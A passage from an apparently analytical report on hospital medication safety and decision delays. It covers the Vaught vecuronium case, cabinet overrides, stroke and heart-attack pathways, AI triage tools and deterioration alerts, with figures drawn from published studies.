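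In March 2022, the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, so the verdict fits a nurse who did not realise which drug she was holding. She had already lost her nursing licence when a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

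If nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, RaDonda Vaught's override was weak evidence of recklessness. She also didn't read the label and left the patient unattended, which was better evidence of neglect. After the verdict, the prosecutor's office said the case had always been about gross neglect and was not an indictment of the nursing profession, according to Wikipedia's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*.

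Critics of the prosecution argued that it would make care more dangerous. AORN (2022), the association of operating-room nurses, asked how many nurses would report their own mistakes under threat of criminal charges. A statement in McKnight's called for a "just culture", which accepts that professionals make mistakes and that systems may fail. ISMP attributes the death to several system failures. Similarly, a state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state punished only Vaught.

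The claim about reporting is a prediction that could be tested by comparing reporting rates before and after the trial. The case makes it plausible, because Vaught admitted the error the same afternoon and the hospital did not report it. Someone can oppose prosecution and still support other punishment. Matthew Garvey, who went to nursing school with Vaught and now plans to defend nurses in similar cases, said in KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death* that he would have fired her too and that the nursing board should have acted immediately. Kentucky responded to the case with a 2024 law that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job.

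### Override lists and name searches

ISMP recommends limiting override lists to drugs that patients need in an emergency, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs and treatments for acute pain or severe vomiting. Such a limit might not have stopped Vaught from getting vecuronium, because critical-care staff use paralysing drugs when they insert a breathing tube urgently. Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its list after the death but left rocuronium, a similar drug, on it. Managers told the inspectors that a delay in getting rocuronium could harm patients more than the override did. During the inspection, a pharmacist typed "RO" and opened a drawer containing three vials.

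Some emergency drugs are among the most dangerous in the hospital, so a short list isn't enough. ISMP advises keeping paralysing drugs in a sealed box or, preferably, in a kit for inserting breathing tubes. A team in an emergency can still get the drug at once, but a nurse who wants a sedative is unlikely to open such a kit.

Since 2019, ISMP has also recommended that nurses enter at least five letters of a drug's name when they search by override. Typing "VERSE" for Versed would not have brought up vecuronium. Three letters would also have ruled out vecuronium, but "VER" matches both Versed and verapamil, a heart drug. *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, describes a later case in which an agitated COVID-19 patient received verapamil by override instead of Versed.

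Longer searches can also cause delays. ISMP's *Call to Action* mentions staff who misspell names, or who forget the rule and then can't find a reversal drug in an emergency. Five letters aren't always enough to tell drugs apart. The article cites a study of hospital drug lists that identified the two high-alert drugs in each list whose names shared the most opening letters. The most common number of shared letters was six. ISMP therefore wants cabinets to require as many letters as it takes to leave one name on the screen. The two largest cabinet makers now offer longer searches, but hospitals have to switch the feature on.

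A rule requiring at least five letters of a drug's name would have left Vaught without a result, because she was searching by brand name. If the cabinet had recognised both brand and generic names, her first search would have found the verified sedative, and she would have had no reason to override.

The advice on lists comes from the 2024–2025 edition of ISMP's guidance. ISMP's page for the 2026 edition, *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, still lists cabinet overrides among 25 safety issues. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety* reports that only 15 practices are current, so the list of 25 must include some that ISMP has retired.

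### A warning about the actual danger

The red box shown to Vaught carried a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, but no warning that the drug would stop her patient's breathing. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, the hospital classed paralysing drugs as high-alert but had no specific precautions in place for nurses removing them by override.

ISMP suggests an alert that makes the nurse select the drug's purpose, with no "Other" option, and confirm that the patient is, or soon will be, on a ventilator. Vaught would have had to confirm this for a woman who was awake and about to have a scan. She could have clicked without reading, but answering honestly would have exposed the mistake.

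Asking physicians for a reason had little effect in the first warfarin trial, but they knew which drugs they had ordered. Vaught didn't know she had the wrong drug, so a question about ventilation could have alerted her to the mix-up.

Such a question works only if nurses see it rarely. A nurse who answered it 20 times in three days for fluids and painkillers would probably stop reading it.

### Scanning and watching the patient

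A barcode scan at the bedside would probably have caught the error. Murphey had an order for midazolam and none for vecuronium, so the scanner would have warned of a mismatch. ISMP now urges hospitals to extend scanning to radiology, emergency departments and other places where patients stay briefly.

The scan is less useful in a true emergency. If a physician has given the order only verbally, the record contains no order to compare with the vial, and the correct drug can trigger the same warning as a wrong one. The nurse then has to read the name aloud or ask a colleague to check it. ISMP recommends reserving formal double checks by a second person for a few high-risk drugs, such as insulin and chemotherapy. A paralysing drug taken by override would be a reasonable addition.

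Some nurses also bypass the barcode check by scanning a substitute, such as an image found online, instead of the barcode on the product. ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* found that only 53% of 93 respondents said their hospitals had fully adopted steps against this, while 76% said they regularly reviewed scanning data. Respondents said one barrier was that nurses often pick the first reason on the list, "barcode scanner broken", which hides the real problem. The respondents were volunteers, so other hospitals may do worse.

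The last safeguard was monitoring Murphey. Vecuronium stops a patient from breathing, but staff who notice in time can ventilate the patient until the drug wears off. Of the missing checks, this one depended least on anyone spotting the mix-up, because midazolam can also depress breathing and Murphey would have needed monitoring even if Vaught had brought the right vial. The hospital's policies did not specify how, or how often, staff should monitor patients after such drugs.

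### Reviewing every override

Reviewing an override afterward is too late to help that patient, but it can show why nurses are using overrides. ISMP asks hospitals to check whether each override was appropriate, whether someone recorded the order, and whether the nurse documented giving the drug. The older *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* advised using override reports to find out what kept pharmacists from reviewing orders first. If Vaught's figure of 20 overrides in three days is right, a weekly review at Vanderbilt could have revealed the problem before Murphey arrived.

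Override totals are hard to judge because there is no national standard for an acceptable rate, as Said, Joosub and colleagues note in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*. The type of cabinet also affects the count. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* reports that recovery rooms, emergency departments and special procedure units had the most overrides in one hospital system. But these units also had cabinets without patient profiles, where every removal looks like an override.

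A more useful report would identify unnecessary overrides. It could list each case in which a nurse took a drug with no matching order while a verified order for another drug was unused in the patient's profile. Vaught's removal of vecuronium fits that description. The cabinet could also make the same comparison before opening the drawer and show the nurse the drug with the verified order.

Reviewers should also look beyond the override log. Patient Safety Solutions describes nurses who took drugs through the cabinet's stock-counting function, removed more than the order called for, or collected drugs for several patients while the drawer was open. If a hospital restricts overrides without fixing the delays that prompt them, it may record fewer overrides but see more of these workarounds.

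### Overriding a pump's dose limits

A nurse can confirm an infusion pump dose above a soft limit but not above a hard one. She can bypass both limits by running the pump in its basic mode, which doesn't check the dose. This is less visible than confirming a dose above a soft limit, and more dangerous.

A nurse sometimes has a good reason to bypass a pump's drug library. A patient with seizures that won't stop may need far more midazolam than one who only needs sedation. If the library has a single entry for the drug, the nurse has to switch to basic mode to exceed the hard limit, and in that mode the pump would accept 200 mg an hour typed by mistake for 20. The pump's software lets hospitals avoid this by setting separate limits for different uses and hospital units. ISMP also recommends separate limits for a large first dose and the slower infusion that follows.

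In the Bogotá intensive care units, roughly 12,000 infusions ran in basic mode. If the units had met ISMP's target of using the dose limits for more than 95% of infusions, fewer than 1,800 would have run that way. Counting only the warnings that nurses confirmed would have missed those 12,000 infusions, so ISMP asks hospitals to measure use of the library every month.

Linking the pump to the electronic health record removes some of the typing. The nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump. The ordered rate then appears on the pump, and she checks it before starting. This would have prevented the typing error in the vancomycin example. But the link would also pass along a wrong order, as the barcode scan did for Pablo Garcia, so the pump still needs its own limits.

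## Where hospital decisions lose time and how steps can be shortened

Nurses at Vanderbilt said they used cabinet overrides to get around delays, so a hospital that wants fewer overrides has to find out where its delays occur.

Decision delay is the time from when a hospital has enough information to act until action begins. It can build up in five stages: noticing the problem, gathering more information, deciding, getting permission and starting. Gathering information counts as delay only if the extra facts couldn't change the treatment or someone could have collected them sooner.

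Suppose that the 01:30 readings for the woman who ran a fever after bowel surgery were enough to justify antibiotics, and that the antibiotic order then took 70 minutes to carry out, as the vancomycin order did.

| Stage | What happens | Clock | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The readings reach the record, the score rises and the nurse reads the message | 01:30–02:25 | 55 |
| Gathering information | The nurse goes to the bedside and looks at the patient | 02:25–02:35 | 10 |
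| Deciding | A physician comes, examines her and orders antibiotics | 02:35–03:00 | 25 |
| Getting permission | The order waits for a pharmacist's approval | 03:00–03:20 | 20 |
| Starting | The pharmacy delivers the bag and the nurse sets up the infusion | 03:20–04:10 | 50 |

Noticing and starting take up 105 of the 160 minutes. If the hospital buys software that updates the score at once, every later step up to the pharmacy happens ten minutes earlier. But if a porter takes drugs to the ward once an hour, at ten to the hour, the bag still arrives at 03:50 and the patient gains nothing.

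When steps happen one after another, their times add up, but steps that happen at the same time take only as long as the slowest one. A hospital therefore has to time every stage before it can tell whether faster software will help.

### Fewer permissions and phone calls

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery of the heart and produces a recognisable pattern on the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. A cardiologist reopens the artery with a balloon in a catheterisation laboratory. At night, the laboratory's staff usually have to come in from home. Door-to-balloon time is the time from the patient's arrival to the opening of the artery. NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises medical research, reported in 2007 that between 150 and 90 minutes, each 15-minute reduction in this time was associated with about six fewer deaths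 per 1,000 patients.

At many hospitals, the emergency physician used to phone a cardiologist to confirm a heart attack diagnosis before anyone called the catheterization team. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Strategies for Reducing the Door-to-Balloon Time in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, surveyed 365 US hospitals about their routines and linked six practices to shorter door-to-balloon times.

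| Practice | Minutes saved, on average |
|---|---|
| The hospital expects staff within 20 minutes of a page, instead of more than 30 | 19.3 |
| The emergency department activates the laboratory while the ambulance is on its way | 15.4 |
| A senior cardiologist is always on site | 14.6 |
| One call to a central operator summons everyone | 13.8 |
| Staff get prompt feedback on their times | 8.6 |
| The emergency physician activates the laboratory | 8.2 |

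Removing the need for a cardiologist's permission had the smallest association with speed, and getting staff to the building quickly had the largest. The six estimates add up to 80 minutes, but no hospital should expect to save that much, because several of the practices shorten the same wait. The survey also compared different hospitals at one point in time, so those that adopted these practices may have been faster partly because they were better organised in other ways.

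Few of the hospitals had adopted these strategies in 2006. Bradley, Nallamothu and colleagues describe the Door-to-Balloon Alliance, a campaign to spread such strategies that more than 900 hospitals later joined. Fewer than half of US hospitals were then meeting the guidelines for prompt treatment.

Software can help clinicians notice urgent cases. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* summarises a randomised trial by Lin and colleagues in which software read the ECGs of patients with suspected heart attacks. The software shortened both the time from arrival to balloon treatment and the time from ECG to balloon treatment. The second result matters more here because the time saved by an early warning could easily have been lost in a later queue.

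Without the cardiologist's veto, the team may come in for patients who don't need it. Larson, Menssen and colleagues (2007) studied 1,335 patients whom physicians had sent for urgent imaging of the heart's arteries and found no artery responsible for a heart attack in 14%. McCabe, Armstrong and colleagues (2012) classified 36% of 411 activations at two San Francisco centres as false. Part of the gap arises because McCabe's group included patients who never had the imaging. Neither study had a comparison group in which a cardiologist approved each call, so we can't determine from them how many false activations a veto would have stopped.

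### Steps done side by side

Stroke teams can save time in a different way, by keeping the checks but doing them at the same time. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A clot-dissolving drug can help, but it helps less with every minute, and it can kill a patient whose stroke is a bleed. Staff therefore have to scan the brain before they inject the drug.

Meretoja, Strbian and colleagues (2012), in *Reducing in-hospital delay to 20 minutes in stroke thrombolysis*, followed stroke patients who received a clot-dissolving drug at Helsinki University Central Hospital. The median time from arrival to treatment fell from 105 minutes in 1998 to 60 in 2003 and 20 in 2011. By 2011, 94% of these patients were treated within an hour of arrival.

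The hospital made 12 changes over those years, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Meretoja said staff should do "as little as possible after the patient has arrived". The ambulance crew's call alerts the stroke team, which prepares while the patient is on the road. The patient goes straight from the ambulance to the scanner, and treatment begins in the scanning room.

Two findings support the idea that preparation made the difference. Patients who had a stroke while already in hospital waited longer than those who came by ambulance, and so did patients who arrived very soon after their symptoms began. In both cases the team had no time to prepare. Extra imaging of the arteries or blood flow doubled the delay, so a hospital should ask whether the images would change the decision to inject.

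Because the hospital introduced the changes over 13 years, no one can say how much each contributed. Results elsewhere have been smaller. NEJM Journal Watch reports that an Australian hospital that adopted three of the changes during weekday office hours cut its median time from 61 minutes to 46.

Another Australian hospital cut its time to treatment from 76 minutes to 33, according to the limbic's *Helsinki model puts Australian stroke patients on fast track for treatment*. Triage staff began calling the stroke team without waiting for a physician, and patients no longer had to wait for a kidney test before their scan. But the share of suspected strokes that ended in treatment fell by half, from 30 of 143 to 14 of 134, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The 33-minute figure therefore comes from only 14 patients, who may have been easier to treat than the earlier 30.

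Faster decisions could also lead to wrong diagnoses. MDedge reports that an editorial accompanying the Helsinki results called matching them "an ethical imperative" but said hospitals should still allow enough time to examine patients accurately and spot reasons not to give the drug. About half of the patients who reach Helsinki as candidates for the drug turn out to have something else, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Perttu Lindsberg, a professor of neurology there, admitted in the interview *How Quickly and Accurately Can Ischemic Stroke Be Diagnosed and Treated* that the hospital had not monitored its accuracy as it became faster.

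His group then checked 1,015 patients in *Diagnosing cerebral ischemia with door-to-thrombolysis times below 20 minutes* (Pihlasviita, Mattila and colleagues, 2018). The first diagnosis was wrong in 150 of them (14.8%), and the group judged that the mistake had possibly or probably worsened the outcome in eight. The study had no slower hospital for comparison, and slower hospitals also misdiagnose strokes. Still, eight in 1,015 is a low rate of harm when clinicians have so little time to decide.

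### Permission given in advance

With a standing order, physicians agree beforehand which patients qualify, so patients don't have to wait for permission. Standing orders at triage are common in adult emergency departments. For example, a nurse can send a patient with a twisted ankle for an X-ray so that the image is ready when the physician arrives.

In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022) draw on earlier research to describe the limits of medical directives. Nurses apply them unevenly, and a department can run only a limited number at once. Children's hospitals have been reluctant to use them, partly because a test that is trivial for an adult can be unpleasant for a child. For example, a toddler who can't urinate into a cup on request may need a catheter.

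The same team, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, asked whether software could place the orders. They trained models on a year of records from 77,219 visits to predict, from the triage nurse's notes and measurements, whether a child had certain conditions. If the predicted probability was high enough, the software would order the matching test at once. Otherwise the child would wait for a physician as usual, so a child the model missed would be no worse off than under current practice.

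That design lets the developers choose a very high threshold. The table gives the best models' results on records held out of training.

| Test | Share of needed tests the software would order | Share of its orders that were right | Average wait from triage to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine dipstick | 30% | 91% | 183 min |
| Electrocardiogram | 60% | 84% | 136 min |
| Bilirubin (a blood test for jaundice) | 90% | 94% | 131 min |
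| Testicular ultrasound | 40% | 88% | 78 min |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 10% | 86% | 163 min |
| Forearm X-ray | 10% | 77% | 123 min |

These orders would be right far more often than most of the alerts described so far. But an order counts as right here if a physician ordered the test or the child had a related diagnosis, so software that copies physicians scores well even if they order too many urine tests. The urine model also made more needless orders for girls aged 2 to 10 than for boys of that age.

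The software would lead to about 5,900 early orders a year, covering at most 7.6% of visits. This estimate multiplies the number of children who needed each test by the share the software would catch. Singh and colleagues say the models might speed up care for 22.3% of all visits, but that figure counts every child who had at least one of the six tests, and the software would miss most of them.

The time saved is probably also less than the Toronto team's potential saving of 165 minutes, the average time between triage and the physician's order. Suppose a physician sees a child 165 minutes after triage and orders a test that takes 40 minutes. The result arrives at minute 205. If software orders the test at triage, the result is ready at minute 40, but the physician still comes at minute 165, so the child leaves only 40 minutes sooner. Other children might gain a little as rooms become free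 earlier.

All of these results come from old records. Singh and colleagues planned a clinical trial next and said that hospitals would need one before using the models widely. In live use, people would also need to be able to stop an order. A nurse who knows that a child had the same test yesterday should be able to cancel the repeat before anyone inserts a catheter, and a parent should be able to refuse it.

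### Software that suggests the triage level

Software can also help sort patients faster without ordering anything. The AI triage tool only recommends a triage level, and the nurse can override it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared the 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Levin and colleagues give the main figures in their economic evaluation of the same visits.

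| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 27% | 25% |
| Level 3 | 49% | 40% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 24% | 35% |
| Median stay | 311 min | 292 min |

Level 3 patients tend to wait longest because they are neither sick enough to go first nor well enough for the fast track. The tool seems to have helped nurses move many of them down. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, Taylor's team attributed 15.6 minutes of the reduction in length of stay to the tool.

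Sicker patients may have gained more. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted news article, reports that high-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Nurses also became better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. The study didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so we don't know whether they lived longer or recovered better.

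Nurses who usually agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed with it always did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would score the same as the software, so the first group's occasional overrides must have improved their results on balance, and the second group's more frequent overrides must have worsened theirs.

Taylor's team pointed out that the high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled, and so better at telling when the software was right. It therefore doesn't follow that nurses should be told to agree more. Pressure to agree might help a weak nurse, but it would remove the corrections that made a strong nurse better than the software.

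Visits also rose by 9.6%, without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues credit the shorter stays with making room for these patients, but shortening stays by 5% lets the same beds serve only about 5.3% more patients. Departments must have been fuller to take the rest. The tool went live at different sites between 2021 and 2023, so part of the growth may have been patients returning after the pandemic.

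Whether the tool pays for itself depends on how one counts costs. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. If most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, as hospital managers tend to assume, $12.6 million of that was extra margin. If each visit costs the same on average, the extra margin was $0.9 million. For a department with more demand than it can meet, a 5% improvement would justify paying up to $66 per visit on the first assumption and less than $5 on the second. A department that already treats everyone who comes would break even at $8 per visit, and only if it used the saved time to cut overtime and agency staff.

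Levin helped develop the tool and now works for Danaher. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that Beckman Coulter, a Danaher business, bought the company formed around the tool. The evaluation's model is public, so a hospital can at least enter its own costs.

### Checking after the action

A hospital can also let treatment start and have an expert review it afterwards. Antibiotics are the best-studied case. Under pre-approval, a prescriber needs a specialist's consent before giving certain antibiotics, whereas under later review the patient gets the drug at once and a specialist checks the choice within days. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warns that pre-approval can delay the first dose and push prescribers towards antibiotics that need no consent.

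*What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma, Avdic and colleagues, 2016) compared pre-approval of antibiotics with later review at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Two medical teams worked under pre-approval for four months while two others had later review, and then the teams swapped. The comparison covered 1,508 patients who received antibiotics. Reviewers judged each prescription against the hospital's guidelines.

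| | Pre-approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions outside the guidelines on day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Prescriptions outside the guidelines on day 3 | 41% | 36% |
| Median days of antibiotic therapy | 8 | 6 |

Pre-approval produced better first choices, but the advantage was gone by the third day. Prescriptions under pre-approval became somewhat worse, presumably because the original approval no longer fit once the patient's test results arrived. Later review caught many of the poor first choices and shortened treatment overall.

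Among 100 patients, later review would leave 23 more with a questionable antibiotic on the first day than prior approval would, but five fewer on the third. That trade is worthwhile if the questionable drugs were merely broader than necessary, since two days on an overly broad drug do limited harm to the patient, but not if they were too weak for the infection. The teams were not randomly assigned, and the main measure was how much antibiotic patients received, so the comparison offers little evidence on how long approvals delayed treatment.

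Prescribers can, however, ignore a later review. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback of Targeted Antimicrobials Use*, specialists at a hospital in the United Arab Emirates made 186 recommendations, most often to stop a drug. Prescribers neither accepted nor carried out 45 of them. Some may have had good reasons, but a review that prescribers don't follow about a quarter of the time is a weaker barrier than a locked order.

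Hospitals can combine prior approval with later review. A South Korean hospital described in *Sustainability and Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Consumption* requires approval for a short list of its most powerful antibiotics. Specialists then review those prescriptions again, along with any course that lasts more than 14 days.

### Where to put the override

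In all these cases a clinician can still veto an action before it starts, cancel it while it is under way, or reverse it afterwards. The choice depends on whether the action can be undone, how much harm waiting would do, and how serious the consequences of a false start would be.

| Position | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Veto before | The action can't be undone and a mistake would be grave | Injecting a paralysing drug or a clot-dissolving one |
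| Cancellation during | Waiting is dangerous, but the first steps are harmless | Calling in a heart team, ordering a test at triage |
| Reversal after | Waiting is dangerous, and a wrong start does little harm before someone looks again | A first dose of antibiotic, a triage level |

Decisions are hardest to speed up when the action is both urgent and irreversible. The Helsinki hospital handles this by splitting the stroke pathway. The ambulance's call is enough to summon the stroke team, and anyone who finds another explanation for the symptoms can send the team away. The injection still waits for a physician who has seen the scan and can veto it, but the hospital has shortened the time before that decision.

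A hypothetical example shows how much delay a misplaced veto can add. Emergency physicians activate a heart team 100 times, and 90 of the patients need it. The hospital then requires a cardiologist to approve each activation first, which takes 15 minutes. The 90 patients who need the team wait a combined 1,350 minutes longer. The hospital avoids at most 10 unnecessary call-outs, so each one avoided adds at least 135 minutes of waiting for patients who need the team.

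If a share *p* of activations is needed and approval takes *t* minutes, the delay for each call-out avoided is

*t* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The result depends heavily on how often activations are false. The table's last column applies the figure of six deaths per 1,000 patients for each 15 minutes of delay. It assumes that the delay itself causes those deaths and that the cardiologist never makes a mistake.

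| False activations out of 100 | Total delay for true cases | Delay per call-out avoided | Call-outs avoided per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,350 min | 135 min | 19 |
| 14, as in Larson's study | 1,290 min | 92 min | 27 |
| 36, as in McCabe's study | 960 min | 27 min | 94 |

Even at the San Francisco rate, few people would accept one death to spare a team 94 trips. The hospital can keep the cardiologist's check without delaying treatment if the emergency physician calls the team immediately and sends her the ECG at the same time. If she still takes 15 minutes and the team takes 20 to arrive, she answers before the procedure could have started, so treatment isn't delayed for the 90 true cases. She sends the team home for the other ten, so those patients avoid an unnecessary procedure, though the team still makes ten wasted trips.

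This works because the check finishes before the first step that can't be undone. If the check takes *c* minutes and that step comes *w* minutes after the start, the check delays the patient only when *c* is greater than *w*, and then by *c* − *w* minutes. If the team were already in the building and ready in five minutes, the same 15-minute check would delay every true case by ten minutes. The hospital would then need a faster check by the cardiologist or have to accept some needless procedures.

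Staff who are often called out for nothing may set off more slowly the next time, and a night call can leave them tired for patients the next day. Cancelling also has to be as quick as activating, so if the team can be brought in with one call to the operator, one call should be enough to turn it back. The emergency physician should be able to make that call too, since she may be the first to find an old ECG with the same pattern.

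## Sepsis and deterioration alerts that call a team

A hospital can use a risk score to call a team to the bedside, much as an emergency physician calls a heart team. The alert about the woman recovering from bowel surgery went to a ward nurse, who could have silenced it for eight hours. The hospital could instead have sent it to its rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to deteriorating ward patients. The score would be no more accurate, but the people receiving it would have the time and the duty to act.

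### Who gets the alert and what they must do

Staff can easily dismiss an alert on a ward screen by doing nothing. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt by Bedoya and colleagues to automate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points score that staff can work out by hand. Ward nurses largely ignored the automated version, and neither intensive care admissions nor hospital deaths changed.

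Escobar's group studied a different arrangement at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals. Its software recalculates each ward patient's risk every hour. A patient reaches the alert threshold when the estimated risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward within the next 12 hours is at least 8%. Ward staff don't see the alert. A specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient using a fixed procedure and contacts the physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse then checks that these steps have happened.

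The physician can still decide that the patient needs nothing more. But by then a nurse has assessed the patient, and someone outside the ward will notice if nobody responds. The rapid response nurses have no regular patients, so answering an alert doesn't mean leaving another patient.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, has no remote nurse and sends its most serious alerts straight to the response team's phones. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group in charge considered sending the alerts to the attending physician or the bedside nurse before choosing the team.

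Some hospitals also set time limits for responding to alerts. In the emergency department described in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, a nurse has five minutes to assess a patient after a sepsis alert, and the core team has 15 minutes to reach the bedside. Staff must record when the alert arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when the physician was told. If treatment is late, these times help show where the delay occurred.

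Sending the alert to everyone would be simpler, but each recipient might leave it to the others. At Mayo Clinic, bedside nurses ignored the isolation alert because they thought responding was someone else's job.

### When the software should stay silent

A response team can't visit every patient with an abnormal score. RWJBarnabas uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the index draws on 31 items in the record and updates every 15 minutes. Scores under 30 are green, 30 to 59 are yellow, and about 60 or more are red, and the system alerts the team only when a patient's score is red.

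The software withholds a red alert in three situations:

- The patient is already receiving intensive care.
- The patient is receiving comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms and not to prolong life.
- The patient has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The rules for intensive care and comfort care are easy to defend, since the patient either has critical-care staff nearby or isn't seeking rescue. The six-hour rule is riskier because a patient in good condition when the team left at 02:00 may be much worse by 05:00. If a physician wrongly dismissed a sepsis alert, the rule would also stop the deterioration alert that might have led someone to correct the mistake.

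DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a similar rule in software at Duke's hospitals. The software updates every 20 minutes, and after paging someone about a patient, it snoozes all notifications about that patient for six hours, or about 18 updates. The pause limits alarm fatigue and lets new data accumulate, but a similar pause made the sepsis model less accurate in the Massachusetts simulation. A hospital could keep the pause but end it early if the score rises by a set amount, or if nobody records a visit within, say, 30 minutes of the page.

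### Deaths after deterioration alerts

Kaiser introduced its programme at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019, after a pilot at the other two. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients at hospitals that had the programme with earlier patients and with patients at hospitals still waiting for it. They used records to work out when the software would have sent an alert for patients in the comparison group.

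Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme died, compared with 20.4% of those outside it. After adjustment for illness, age and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower in the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Unadjusted mortality fell at all 19 hospitals. The researchers estimate that the programme avoided three deaths per 1,000 ward patients. They also estimate that it avoided 520 deaths a year, but three per 1,000 of the 153,000 yearly hospitalisations they cite would be about 460.

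It isn't clear how the programme would have saved these patients. The researchers compared vital-sign checks, treatments and changes in care directives between the groups and found no clinically significant differences. They couldn't rule out that a broad change in hospital culture, rather than the alerts, had lowered mortality.

In a 2026 *NEJM AI* study, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients treated before the RWJBarnabas programme began with those treated after, covering 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

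After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.76, so some of the apparent improvement came from treating patients who were less likely to die. With a starting mortality of 23.1%, the adjusted ratio implies a fall to about 19.8%, or 3.3 percentage points instead of the raw 4.5.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the alerts. Staffing, treatments and the mix of patients may all have changed. RWJBarnabas was also completing its move to Epic's record software, due to finish in October 2024. The group called "high-risk" can also change. Suppose 100 patients reach a red score before the programme and 23 of them die. Training then leads nurses to record more observations, so 30 milder cases also reach a red score, and one of those patients dies. Mortality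 among red patients falls from 23% to 18.5% (24 of 130) even though the programme saved no one. Statistical adjustment corrects for this only if the record captures how ill the patients were.

The effect also seems too large for extra team calls alone to explain. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a team call and, after adjustment, about three fewer ended in death, so the team would have had to prevent one death for every four extra calls. The team may also have reached other patients sooner. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and automatic notifications.

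### Patients just below the threshold

One way to check such a result is to look at patients who score slightly under 60. They are in the same hospitals during the same months, but the software doesn't notify the team about them. If their mortality fell as much as that of the red patients, a general improvement would explain both declines. If it stayed the same, the alerts would be a more likely cause. However, staff trained to watch for deterioration may also take better care of these lower-scoring patients, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

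*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) compared patients whose scores peaked just above and just below the alert threshold. The hospital used the same Epic index, but its alert led the patient's nurse and physician to confer. Patients just above and just below the threshold are about equally ill, but only those above it set off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the staff's response. The method assumes that nobody can deliberately move a score across the threshold. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such designs, notes that Gallo's group reported checks on this and other assumptions.

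The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four general medicine units. At the threshold, the intervention reduced the share of patients with an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The true effect could therefore be tiny or very large, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

"Escalation" here meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A nurse and physician who had already conferred might have seen less need to call the team, and that would count as a success even if the patient was just as ill. At RWJBarnabas, more team calls were part of the intended effect, so although both results can be good news, they don't confirm each other.

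Randomised trials have had mixed results. Kollef and colleagues found shorter hospital stays when an alert went to clinicians, but no change in intensive care transfers or deaths. Escobar's group describe that trial as more rigorous than their own but much smaller. A later trial of the CONCERN system randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports hospital mortality of 0.55% in units that used the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

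CONCERN estimates risk from nurses' documentation. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, lead researcher Sarah Rossetti says it makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. If so, the software may help more by passing on a nurse's worry to people who can act on it than by discovering that a patient is in danger.

### A weak score with a strong response

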